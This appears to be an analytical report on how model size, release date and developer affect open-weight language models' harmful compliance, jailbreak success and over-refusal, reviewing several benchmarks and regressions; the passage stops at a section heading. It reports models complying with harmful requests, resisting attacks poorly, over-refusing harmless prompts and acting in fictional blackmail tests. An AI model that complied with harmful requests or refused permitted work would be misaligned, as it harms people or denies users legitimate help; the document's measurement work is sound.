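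Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behavior is stable within a family across generations and sizes, and that post-training shapes it more than size does. Their evidence on generations comes from ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements about social groups. They compared three generations each of Llama and Qwen, all with 7B or 8B parameters. Harmful compliance was at or below 0.11% in all six models, too close to zero to vary much between generations. Over-refusal was stable in Qwen, at 3.24%, 2.67% and 3.32%, but in Llama it rose from 6.62% to 17.08% and then fell to 8.61%. On OR-Bench, Qwen's harmful compliance fell from 4.30% in Qwen1.5 to 0.33% in Qwen2, a change that the ToxiGen scores do not show.

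They also ran an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between families with the spread inside them:

F = (variance between family means) / (variance within families)

The F statistic was 5.73 for over-refusal (p = 0.07) and 3.42 for harmful compliance (p = 0.14). Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires F above 7.71 with two families of three models each. The audit's own test therefore hasn't established a difference between the families, but they may still differ, because a test on six data points can detect only very large differences.

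The choice of judge is another weak point. Hasan and Biswas used two, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their harmful-compliance rates were only weakly correlated (r = 0.356). On ToxiGen, the Llama judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11%, and the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%. The main results use the Llama judge. One of the researchers checked 50 answers on which the judges had disagreed and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These figures can't both be right, because they add up to 88 and the researcher could agree with only one judge on each answer.

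### Two pairs from the summer of 2025

The Huawei data include two pairs of larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (117B total parameters, 5.1B active) came out eight days after Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air (106B total, 12B active). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (21B total, 3.6B active) and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B both came out in August 2025. The second pair is a looser match because Seed-OSS is a dense model and uses ten times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-20b.

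In the ranking of 32 models by Li and colleagues, the two gpt-oss models are among the three safest, while GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS-36B rank below Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that was already a year old. The average attack success rate of gpt-oss-20b was up to 55% lower than that of other models, and it was much lower than that of Seed-OSS. Li and colleagues suggest that such differences between families may indicate how much each company invests in safety research.

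The ranking uses each model's worst result across several attack settings, which accounts for much of the gap. Seed-OSS gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of requests in one setting without an added attack and to 96.5% under the strongest attack. gpt-oss-120b was also almost perfectly safe on the three datasets of direct requests when Li and colleagues added no attack. The difference between OpenAI's models and ByteDance's could therefore be very small on direct requests without an added attack.

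There is a good argument for judging open-weight models by their worst-case score. Anyone can download them and try as many attacks as they like, and the developer can't block an account or patch the copy, so a model that fails badly in one setting is a risk even if it does well in the others. The argument is weaker for judging the developer's effort. A company might train carefully against the misuse it expects but miss one type of attack, and the worst-case score wouldn't reflect that training.

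The ranking covers all four models under the same number of conditions, but the conditions with reasoning off may still favor OpenAI, because gpt-oss may have reasoned anyway. Some of the gap may therefore exist because gpt-oss did some reasoning and its rivals did none.

On SorryBench, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air had similar attack success rates with reasoning on. The rates were 10.36% and 12.88% under the weaker type of added attack, and 43.79% and 39.00% under the strongest. The models come from different companies and differ threefold in total size, so it would be hard to argue from these figures that either company put more into safety.

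Mistral's position in the ranking also depends on which model represents it. The family is among the three most vulnerable, but Ministral 3 14B, released in December 2025, outperforms GLM-4.5-Air and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. The large gap for Mistral 7B therefore applies to that early model rather than to the whole family.

### A pair from 2026

Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B are close in size and belong to the same recent generation. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both on harmful requests in English and seven African languages. It combines 100 standard requests, versions of them adapted to African settings, and 343 new requests written by people in Nigeria. GPT-4.1 judged each answer as harmful help, a refusal or a "deflection", meaning an answer that is off-target, incomplete or evasive.

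On direct requests in English, Gemma 4 31B gave harmful help 15.4% of the time and Qwen3.5 27B 5.4%. In the African languages the rates were 16.6% and 7.9%. The 10-point gap in English has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it's unlikely to be chance. The two models deflected about equally often, so the gap comes from Qwen refusing more often. SSP-Bench reports a wider gap in the same direction, with 20.0% for Gemma and 0.9% for Qwen. Two teams using different prompts and judges therefore both found Qwen the safer of the two.

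The gap shrinks under attack on the standard requests. With a single-turn attack added, Gemma 4 gave harmful help on 4 of the 100 standard English requests and Qwen3.5 on 2. Averaged over all eight languages, the rates on the standard requests were 21% for Gemma 4 and 22% for Qwen3.5. The gap returns on the new requests set in African contexts, where the rates were 33.3% for Gemma 4 and 20.6% for Qwen3.5.

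Part of Qwen's advantage in that last comparison may not reflect safety. Under attack, Qwen deflected 32% of the new requests in English, and Gemma deflected 4%. Language can't explain this difference, because the requests were in English. Some of Qwen's reasoning may have run out of space before reaching an answer, since the judge's definition of deflection covers incomplete responses. The match on reasoning mode is also uncertain, because the paper lists Gemma 4 31B among the reasoning models given a 2,000-token limit but doesn't list Qwen3.5 27B.

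Akinode and colleagues measured how often models refuse harmless prompts, but their published results cover eight other models. Qwen3.5 27B refused 16.1% of harmless prompts on SSP-Bench, so its lower rate of harmful help probably comes with less help on harmless requests.

### How far the type of harm changes the answer

The subject of a request can affect compliance more than the model's developer does. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five open-weight models for operational help with 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of harm. Compliance averaged 14.7% for human trafficking, 25.0% for election interference, 49.7% for labor abuse and 85.7% for designing surveillance systems.

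Bugaud found that the area of harm accounted for 35.6% of the variation in scores, the scenario within an area for 26.3%, and the model for 14.6%. The rest came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular scenarios. Within labor abuse, compliance ranged from 0% on exploiting migrants to 84.4% on monitoring workers.

Three of the five models are close in size, and their average rates are also fairly close.

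| Model | Parameters | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 32B | 50.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12B | 57.4% |

The full range is 41 points, and the three middle models span 11. Bugaud writes that those three are "not cleanly separated". Only Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are properly matched, with releases a month apart, and the 4.5-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Matching by size removes most of the gap, but it also excludes Llama and Mistral, the two families at the extremes. These data can't show whether those two are at the extremes because of their size or their developer.

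Bugaud used Gemma 3 27B as the main judge, so it graded its own answers. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed closely with it on a sample of 140 answers, which makes a large bias unlikely.

The gap between two families can also depend on the subject of the requests. Llama 3.3 complied with 5% of the trafficking requests and Gemma 3 with 8%, but on surveillance the rates were 52% and 93%. A benchmark with mostly trafficking questions would show almost equal compliance rates for Meta and Google, while one with mostly surveillance questions would show a difference of about 40 points. Bugaud observes that compliance was lowest in areas with dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, and highest in areas with neither. Developers may have trained their models most heavily to refuse plainly criminal requests, though Bugaud lists several other explanations.

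Open-weight model families barely differ in how often they refuse requests for help with designing toxins. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 631 such requests to 32 models, 17 of them open-weight. Mistral 7B v0.3 had the highest refusal rate of the 17, at 5.9%. gpt-oss-120b refused 2.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 refused none. Several leading closed models were almost as permissive.

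Quan and colleagues also used software to estimate how often an answer might work, without laboratory tests. The families differ on this measure, but in a different order from the refusal tests. gpt-oss-120b had the highest score of the open-weight models, at 43.3%, and gpt-oss-20b scored 18.4%. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 11.6%, and the Mistral models all scored below 2%. After accounting for refusals, the score still correlated strongly with a model's biology capability (partial rank correlation of 0.82). Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, matched on size and date, refused almost nothing but scored 6.3% and 0.3%. A safety ranking based on this score alone would put OpenAI last and Mistral near the top, close to the reverse of the Huawei ranking.

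## What happens when size, date and family enter one statistical model?

Matching discards most of the data. For example, only seven of Huawei's 32 models ended up in a matched pair. A regression can use every model, because it estimates how the harmful-compliance rate changes with size and date and then measures the remaining difference between families. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) ran such a regression on 45 open-weight models and found almost no remaining difference between families. If that holds in general, rankings of open-weight families mostly reflect how old and how small the ranked models are.

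### A simulated hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto had each of 72 models control a simulated robot in a hospital room with patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as moving to a place, picking up an object, switching a machine on or off, and changing patient records. Each model received 270 harmful instructions as direct requests, 30 in each of nine categories, including privacy violations, theft of supplies and delays to emergency care. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever a model allowed it. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers did not formally check its judgments against those of human raters.

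The violation rate, which is the harmful-compliance rate on this test, averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Among open-weight families, Llama had the highest average, at 80.7% over 17 models, all of them above 60%. Gemma averaged 64.4% and Qwen 63.4%, so Llama's average was 17.3 points higher than Qwen's before any adjustment.

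### The regression

The researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression, which combines ordinary predictors with a term for the group that each observation belongs to. For language model i in family f, it is

rateᵢ = μ + β₁Sᵢ + β₂Dᵢ + u_f + εᵢ

with u_f ~ N(0, τ²) and εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

- rateᵢ is the model's violation rate, from 0 to 1.
- Sᵢ is its size. The researchers took the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, so Sᵢ = 1 means one standard deviation larger than average.
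- Dᵢ is its release date, counted in days from the earliest release and rescaled in the same way.
- μ is the expected rate for a model of average size and date.
- β₁ and β₂ are the changes in the rate for one standard deviation of size and of date.
- u_f is the family's random intercept, the amount by which all its models sit above or below what their size and date predict.
- εᵢ is whatever remains for the individual model.

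N(0, τ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The regression estimates the variance between families, τ², instead of a separate effect for each family. The intraclass correlation, τ² / (τ² + σ²), is the share of the remaining variation that lies between families.

The regression excluded families with only one model, which left 45 models in four families. Three are Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the fourth is either Microsoft's Phi or DeepSeek.

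| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate at average size and date (μ) | 69.2% | 64.8% to 73.5% |
| Size, per standard deviation (β₁) | −10.5 points | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| Release date, per standard deviation (β₂) | −13.0 points | −17.6 to −8.5 |
| Variance between families (τ²) | about 0 | not reported |
| Variance between models (σ²) | 0.022 | not reported |

Larger and newer models both had lower violation rates, and the two effects are about equally large. The effects are fairly easy to tell apart in this sample. The reported standard errors are 0.025 and 0.023, only slightly above the roughly 0.022 that both would be if size and date were unrelated.

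Individual models still differ from the rate that their size and date predict, typically by about 15 points (the square root of 0.022 is about 0.148).

Nakao and Takemoto conclude that size and recency largely explain the differences between families, and expect the gap to narrow as developers replace small, old models. They call the zero "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the comparison has only four families.

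### How much older would Llama have to be?

At 13.0 points per standard deviation of release date, the 17.3-point gap between Llama and Qwen corresponds to 1.33 standard deviations. If we assume the 45 releases were spread evenly over two years, one standard deviation would be 24/√12, or 6.9 months, and the gap would correspond to about nine months.

An average age difference of nine months is plausible, since the Llama models date from 2024 while Qwen and Gemma releases run into 2026. Release date alone could therefore account for the whole raw gap.

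Size could not plausibly do the same, because the average sizes of the Llama and Qwen models would have to differ by 17.3/10.5, or 1.65, standard deviations. If one standard deviation is a factor of four in parameter count, the Llama models would have to average about a tenth of the size of the Qwen models. That is very unlikely, because the sample includes Llama models with 70B parameters.

The calculation assumes that the effect of release date is 13 points. If models from the same developer improve more slowly than that, part of the apparent date effect is a difference between developers.

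### Two families and two dates

An invented example shows how this can happen. Family A released all its models in 2024, and they average 80%. Family B released all its models in 2026, and they average 60%. Perhaps rates fall by 10 points a year everywhere and the two developers are equally careful. Perhaps date has no effect and A's developer is 20 points worse. A fall of 5 points a year plus a developer gap of 10 points fits just as well. With b for the yearly fall and g for the developer gap, the data provide only

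2b + g = 20

which has infinitely many solutions. Statisticians call this collinearity, meaning that two predictors move together so closely that the data cannot separate their effects. Adding more 2024 models from A would not help.

Overlapping dates solve the problem. Suppose both families released a model in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 80% | 78% | no model |
| Family B | no model | 62% | 60% |

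The within-family estimate is a fall of 2 points a year, the same in both families. The pooled estimate, which ignores family and fits one line through all four models, is a fall of 10 points a year. It is steeper because family A is both older and worse.

The estimated gap between developers depends on the rate of improvement used to adjust for release date. On average, A's models are 18 points worse and one year older than B's. Subtracting a year of improvement at the pooled rate leaves a gap of 8 points, while subtracting it at the within-family rate leaves 16. The two models from 2025 also differ by 16 points, so the pooled rate understates the real gap by half.

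The pooled slope is a weighted average:

b_pooled = (V_w b_w + V_b b_b) / (V_w + V_b)

Here b_w is the within-family slope and b_b is the slope between the family averages. V_w and V_b measure how much the dates vary within families and between them. In the example b_w is −2, b_b is −18 and both V terms equal 1, which gives −10.

A plain random intercept also produces a weighted average of the two slopes, with weights that depend on how precisely each is estimated, as Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019) show in *Fixed and random effects models*. They write that this average has little substantive meaning if the slopes differ. In their example from American politics, richer states tend to elect Democrats while richer voters within a state tend to support Republicans, so a single slope for income would describe neither pattern.

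A mixed-effects regression would still detect the difference between A and B if the numbers were as tidy as the invented ones. The regression is much more likely to miss that difference when individual models scatter by 15 points.

Some of Nakao and Takemoto's own results suggest that the slopes do differ. They report a weaker or irregular date trend in some families, including Qwen. Gemma's safety also rose and fell between generations in Mitra's tests. If rates fall more slowly within these families than across the whole sample, 13 points per standard deviation is too much to subtract for age, and the date coefficient includes some of the developer effect. Nakao and Takemoto also remark that Llama's rates stayed high even at 70B, which they take as a sign that training data and alignment matter more than size alone. That is hard to reconcile with a family effect of zero.

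Comparisons within model families give better support for the size coefficient. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) found that the single-turn attack success rate fell steeply as model size increased in both Llama and Qwen, though an earlier benchmark had shown no such link.

### What an estimate of zero is worth with four families

Four families provide very little information about how much families vary in general. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) studied the same problem in ecology in *Fixed or random?*. They ran thousands of simulations of plant heights on two to eight mountains, in which the mountains truly differed. With fewer than five mountains, the estimated variance between them was biased toward zero and was often exactly zero.

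A similar calculation is possible for the language models. Suppose the four families had m = 11 models each, close to the real average. The estimate is zero whenever the family averages vary no more than the scatter between individual models would produce by chance. The probability of that is

P(zero) = P( χ²₃ < 3σ² / (σ² + mτ²) )

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of families. With σ² = 0.022, this gives the following.

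| True standard deviation between families | Typical gap between the best and worst of four | Chance of estimating zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 61% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 28% |
| 10 points | 21 points | 8% |

A zero is thus fairly good evidence against gaps of 20 points between these families, and weak evidence against gaps of 10. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes that the size and date coefficients are correct. If the date coefficient has absorbed some of the difference between developers, a zero becomes more likely whatever the true gap is.

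When the family variance is zero, the family term drops out of the regression. Oberpriller and colleagues point out that the result is virtually the same as a regression that omits the grouping variable. In the published table, every coefficient has 42.0 degrees of freedom (45 models minus three ordinary coefficients), as it would in a regression without families. The published coefficients are therefore pooled estimates, like the line through all four models in the invented example.

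This matters for the size and date coefficients too. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few groups hardly distorts the estimated effects of the ordinary predictors, even though it makes the estimated variance between groups too small. But Gomes drew the predictors at random, regardless of group, whereas release dates differ systematically between Llama and Qwen. *Understanding, choosing, and unifying multilevel and fixed effect approaches* warns that estimates of this type are biased when there is a confounder at the group level.

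### The regression with a separate term for each family

Oberpriller and colleagues recommend a different regression when the variance comes out as zero. It gives each family its own fixed effect:

rateᵢ = β₁Sᵢ + β₂Dᵢ + α_f + εᵢ

Each family has its own α_f, with no assumption that these values come from a common distribution or are unrelated to size and date. β₁ and β₂ then depend only on comparisons within families, and the difference between two families' α values is the developer effect on this test. Nakao and Takemoto do not report such a regression, but they have published their instructions, code and list of models, so another group could run it.

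The result would be imprecise. Suppose 10 of the 45 models were Qwen models, alongside the 17 under the Llama label. With a scatter of 15 points per model, the Llama–Qwen gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points before any adjustment for date. If family membership accounted for half the variation in the two families' release dates, the margin would grow by a factor of

√( 1 / (1 − R²) ) = √( 1 / (1 − 0.5) ) ≈ 1.41

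to about 16 points. Here R² is the share of the variation in date that family membership explains. A true gap of 10 or 15 points could easily go undetected, and so could a true gap of zero.

Bell and colleagues prefer to keep the random intercept and add each group's average as a predictor, which separates the within-group and between-group slopes. Here the added predictors would be each family's average size and average date. Estimating two between-family slopes and an intercept from only four families would leave one degree of freedom, too few for a useful test.

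Some bias can be worth accepting for greater precision, as Bell and colleagues also acknowledge. A hospital predicting a new open-weight model's violation rate from its size and release date may reasonably use the pooled figures, but they are a poor basis for judging whether one company trains its models more carefully than another.

### A check on 12,150 responses

The main regression has a technical weakness, because a straight line can predict violation rates above 100%. Nakao and Takemoto therefore ran a second regression on the individual responses, 270 from each of the 45 models. It has the form

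log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + β₁S + β₂D + u_f + v_i

where p is the probability that a model goes along with an instruction, p/(1 − p) is the odds, and v_i is a random intercept for the individual model. The last term is needed because 270 answers from the same model are not 270 independent pieces of evidence about size or date.

The coefficients were −0.608 for size and −0.692 for date. Since e^−0.692 is 0.50, a model one standard deviation newer has half the odds of a violation. A model with a 69% violation rate would drop to about 53% if it were one standard deviation newer, or to about 55% if it were one standard deviation larger. Both effects are clearly distinguishable from chance, and the family variance was again effectively zero.

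The two regressions agree, so the result doesn't depend on fitting the violation rate with a straight line. But the zero from the second regression is not independent evidence about families, because both regressions use the same 45 models from four families and so have the same overlap between family and date.

### A similar regression with a different outcome

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), a closely related analysis from earlier in the year, tested 75 open and closed model configurations on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to put at risk. It measured how far each configuration's choices were from the average human preferences in a large survey.

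Larger models came closer to human preferences, but release date was not a significant predictor once the regression included size and family (p = 0.76). In the robot study, date had the larger coefficient. Takemoto cautions that 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, which may be too short a period to reveal a gradual trend.

Family had a small but nonzero effect. When that regression's logarithmic estimates are converted to percentages, a difference of one standard deviation between families changed the distance from human preferences by about 4%, while a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 24%. The small family effect is unsurprising because developers probably don't train their models on these dilemmas. They do train them to refuse harmful requests, so their choices should matter more for refusals. A date control that works for one outcome may be unnecessary for another,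 and neither study shows how much families differ in ordinary chat.

### What the Llama label covers

The Llama average includes models that groups other than Meta trained further. Nakao and Takemoto tested 14 medical models, most of them general-purpose models that outside groups had trained further on medical material. The regression included 45 of the 46 open-weight models and had only four families, so the researchers must have counted the medical models under the families they were built from. At least five of the 17 Llama models are medical models made by outside groups, including two sizes of Med42 and versions of UltraMedical built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

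Their effect on the average is probably small. Across the 14 pairs, the medical version's violation rate was on average 3.4 points lower than its general-purpose counterpart's, but it was lower in only seven pairs. UltraMedical did better than its parents, while OpenBioLLM did worse.

A medical model inherits much of its parent's training, so the two are not independent observations in the regression. The 45 models therefore provide less information than 45 separately trained models would, and the published intervals are probably too narrow. A medical model's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its safety training, because its parent's developer may have done most of that training months earlier.

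The regression also leaves out the Mistral and gpt-oss families, which were at opposite ends of the Huawei ranking. Omitting them makes the variation between families look smaller than it is among open-weight models as a whole.

### Chat refusals and robot commands

Llama came last in the robot test but first in Maddula's chat test, where Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest harmful-compliance rate of the five models.

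The difference probably arises because the model writes an answer in a chat test but plans a sequence of commands in the robot test. Nakao and Takemoto cite evidence that models which reliably refuse in conversation refuse much less often when they must reply in a fixed format. If refusals learned in chat carry over poorly to robot commands, a developer who put a lot of work into them would gain little on this test, and developers would differ less. The zero would then apply to robot control and not to the requests that most safety rankings use.

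Llama 3.2 3B refused 57.0% of the harmless instructions, the highest over-refusal rate of all 72 models, so it carried out at most 43% of them. Yet it complied with more than 60% of the harmful ones. Because it obeyed harmful instructions more often than harmless ones, it probably has trouble understanding the task, and its score is weak evidence of how carefully Meta trained it to refuse.

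## Which factors should be controlled for when judging a developer's safety effort?

The right controls depend on the question. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, adjusting for size and release date left almost no variation between model families. The adjusted comparison helps show whether Llama models behave differently from other models of the same size and age. It doesn't show which model a hospital should install. It also doesn't show a regulator which company worked harder on safety, because that work may be part of the reason newer models are safer.

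### Three questions, three sets of controls

A buyer deciding which model is safer to deploy should compare unadjusted rates, because a rate adjusted for size, release date and reasoning mode would not describe any model they could download. The test should use the reasoning mode and the kinds of requests that the buyer expects.

Refusals are only half of the deployment question, because a model that knows little can't help much with a harmful request. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) combines the two as

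effective dangerous capability = willingness to answer dangerous questions × capability

Suppose model A answers 10% of dangerous questions and gets 80% of those answers right, while model B answers 30% and gets 10% right. Multiplying the two rates gives 8% for A and 3% for B, so B is less dangerous by this measure even though it refuses less often. The product is only a rough proxy for danger because the accuracy rate is measured on harmless questions. The same paper reports that removing the safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models, though it covers only Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A buyer who worries about misuse of the weights should not control for size, because size is part of the danger.

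Comparing the safety of developers' models on equal terms requires holding size, release date and reasoning mode constant. Judging which developer put more effort into safety is harder because some of these factors result from that effort.

| Question | Size | Release date | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is safer to deploy? | Leave as it is | Leave as it is | Test the mode the buyer will use |
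| Whose models are safer at equal size and date? | Hold equal | Hold equal | Hold equal |
| Which developer put more effort into safety? | Hold equal | Remove changes that affect every developer, but keep the developer's own revisions | Report both modes |

### A causal diagram in words

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, choose controls by drawing arrows from causes to effects. Three chains of arrows cover most of the effort question:

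- budget → safety effort → post-training → harmful-compliance rate
- budget → model size → harmful-compliance rate
- calendar time → methods available to everyone → post-training → harmful-compliance rate

Budget is a confounder. As Al-Kaswan and colleagues pointed out, a rich company can afford both more safety work and larger models, so effort and size rise together. Outsiders rarely know a company's budget, but holding model size fixed removes the confounding that comes through size. Cinelli and colleagues count a variable like size as a good control even though it isn't the common cause itself.

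Post-training is a mediator, because safety effort lowers the rate largely by changing post-training. Comparing only models with equally good post-training therefore removes most of the effect of that effort. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias, and add that controlling for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator.

Whether to control for model size depends on the question. If the cause under study is the buyer's choice of developer, size is a mediator. For example, a developer may publish a 1B model because customers want to run one on a phone, and that choice of size affects its safety results. The deployment question concerns the total effect of choosing that developer, including the part that comes through size. The matched question concerns only the rest of the effect, so it is correct to hold size fixed.

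Holding a mediator such as model size fixed can introduce a new bias if something unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, a developer's intended customers could affect both the size of its models and how often they refuse. One developer may make 8B models for a consumer app and another may make them for researchers, and each may train its models to refuse accordingly. The refusal rates of these equally sized models would then partly reflect their intended customers.

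### How much an adjustment can hide

*Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) illustrates the problem with smoking in pregnancy. Among about 10 million births in the United States, babies of mothers who smoked were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die in their first 28 days. Adjusting for birth weight lowered the ratio to 2.03. Smoking slows a baby's growth, and birth weight reflects that growth, so the adjustment probably removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate.

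Suppose a developer's extra safety effort lowers its models' harmful-compliance rate by 20 percentage points, 15 through a newer round of post-training and 5 through filtered pretraining data. A comparison that controls for the post-training round would credit the developer with only 5 points.

Schisterman and colleagues wrote that this kind of bias typically shrinks an effect toward zero. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also enlarge an effect or reverse its sign. In its simulated example, women with more education had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points, because the more educated women smoked less and this had offset most of their extra risk from other causes.

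Model size can offset safety training in the same way, because larger models often do worse on elaborate or multi-turn attacks. If a developer's training lowers its models' attack success rate (ASR) by 15 points but their larger size raises it by 12, they look only 3 points safer than a rival's models as released, but 15 points safer at equal size. If size raised the rate by 20 points, they would look 5 points worse before adjustment and 15 points better after it. A gap that grows under adjustment therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, and the gaps before and after adjustment don't necessarily set limits on the developer's effort.

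### Release date mixes two things

Adjusting for release date avoids unfairly faulting a 2023 model for lacking training that researchers first described in 2025. But a developer that revises its safety training often will have newer models, so the adjustment also removes part of the measured benefit of that work.

Schisterman and colleagues distinguish adjusting for a cause of a mediator, which leaves the effect under study intact, from adjusting for a consequence of the mediator, which hides part of that effect. Calendar time is a cause of better post-training, because methods accumulate regardless of what any one company does. The date of a company's latest revision, however, is partly a consequence of its own effort. A regression that includes only "release date" can't separate the two.

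To judge effort, it makes sense to pick a day and compare the newest model of a given size that each developer offered on that day. A developer that hasn't revised its model for 18 months is then judged on that old model. This method is also imperfect, because a developer may have stopped releasing models of that size for commercial reasons.

Li and colleagues report that Mistral's 14B model of December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of Mistral 7B v0.3, which they date to September 2023. They take this as a sign that Mistral now puts more emphasis on safety. If a regression attributed the whole drop to the 27 months between the releases, it would give Mistral's safety effort no credit.

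*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require several steps. Llama 3.1 70B met 22% of the grading criteria on these tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B met 61%. The two models are the same size and were released less than five months apart, so the difference probably comes from Meta's revised post-training. A study of Meta's safety effort needs to keep that difference in its comparison. Part of the difference may reflect skill rather than willingness to do harm, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe and the newer model follows instructions better.

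### Is reasoning mode part of the effort?

Reasoning mode is a design decision that developers make for different reasons. OpenAI trained its reasoning models to consult a safety policy before they answer, so reasoning in gpt-oss is partly a safety measure. If a developer adds reasoning to improve mathematics scores, any change in safety is a side effect.

Comparing models only with reasoning on would test both developers' designs fairly, but it would hide a developer's choice to make its model reason by default. Comparing models in their default modes would credit the developer for that choice without showing whether it was made for safety. Qwen3-Next complicates this further because Alibaba produced both a safe and a less safe version in the same release, with one budget and one pretrained model. Reporting both modes avoids having to choose which one represents the company's effort.

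### Can a safety score reveal effort?

Li and colleagues think the gaps between model families can be read as signs of "varying institutional investments in safety research" and of how mature each developer's training process is. This is a reasonable hypothesis, because refusal doesn't appear reliably without training, and companies that say little about safety have often produced the models with the highest rates of unsafe responses.

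Investment differs from maturity, since two companies could spend the same amount and get different results if one has more skilled staff or better training data. When comparing model designs, Li and colleagues caution that developers' safety data, methods and efforts are "not directly comparable".

A developer can also get a good score with little effort by using published methods and public sets of refusals, which are free. Small amounts of training can have large effects. Yin and colleagues cut a distilled model's ASR by 27 points with only 700 safety examples. A gap that large between two companies could therefore come from a few days of work.

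A high rate may reflect a deliberate decision to leave safeguards to whoever deploys the model, which is how Cisco's researchers interpreted the documents of Meta and Mistral. A developer that spent its safety budget on a separate filter would get no credit in a test of the model alone. Leaving safeguards to deployers may itself be criticized as low effort, since anyone can download the weights and skip the filter. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but supporting it requires evidence about the company's choices, which a score doesn't provide.

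How much a safety failure reveals about a developer's effort depends partly on the type of request. Training a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests takes little skill, and the methods are years old. If a recent model complies with most of these requests, its developer probably either chose not to train refusals or didn't check whether the training worked. Training a model to resist elaborate attacks is much harder, so a model's failure to resist them is weaker evidence of low effort.

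### Capability and training compute as alternatives to parameter count

Parameter count is a poor measure of what a model can do, since an 8B model from 2025 can match a much larger one from 2024. Two alternatives are capability scores and training compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining.

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used both to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score, which captured 70.8% of the variation between models. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation. They estimated compute, when developers had not published it, as

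training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as a 70B model trained on 2 trillion. Matching on compute would group these two models together, but matching on size would not.

"Safetywashing," a paper by Ren and colleagues, found that about half of the safety benchmarks studied mostly tracked capability. With scores set so that higher always meant safer, a test of everyday moral knowledge had a correlation of +82% with capability, and one of resistance to flattery had −67%. Three sets of attacks on models' refusals tracked capability less closely. Their correlations ran from −28% to −43% with capability and from −9% to −23% with compute, so more capable models were slightly easier to attack. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, and the paper recommends reporting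 every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and later results vary too much for any single correction for capability to suit every test. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents that follow instructions better also behave more safely on long computer tasks, especially among closed models. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was largely unrelated to a model's inclination to do dangerous things. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of +0.08 between capability and resistance to attack in 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 after they expanded the set to 41, though the difference could be due to chance.

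The audit by Wang, Han and colleagues also provides the best evidence that developers still differ after controlling for capability. They adjusted the safety results of 41 open and closed models for scores on two knowledge exams, then compared the seven organizations with at least three models each. On a scale from 0 (no difference between organizations) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was 0.57 for resistance to attack and 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Leaving out any one organization kept the first value between 0.41 and 0.69 and the second between 0.27 and 0.39. Within organizations, capability and safety were almost unrelated on average (+0.26 and −0.14).

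This differs sharply from the zero in the robot study, but the two results are compatible. The audit includes closed models, which may have extra safeguards, and it adjusts for knowledge instead of size and release date, so release date could explain some of the difference between organizations.

Post-training changes a model's capability, so adjusting for an exam score measured afterward can remove part of the effect of that training. Pretraining compute avoids this problem because it is fixed before post-training starts, but figures for it are harder to find. Even with estimates, Ren and colleagues could obtain them for only 21 of their 26 chat models.

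### Separating size from date in a study of AI-written code

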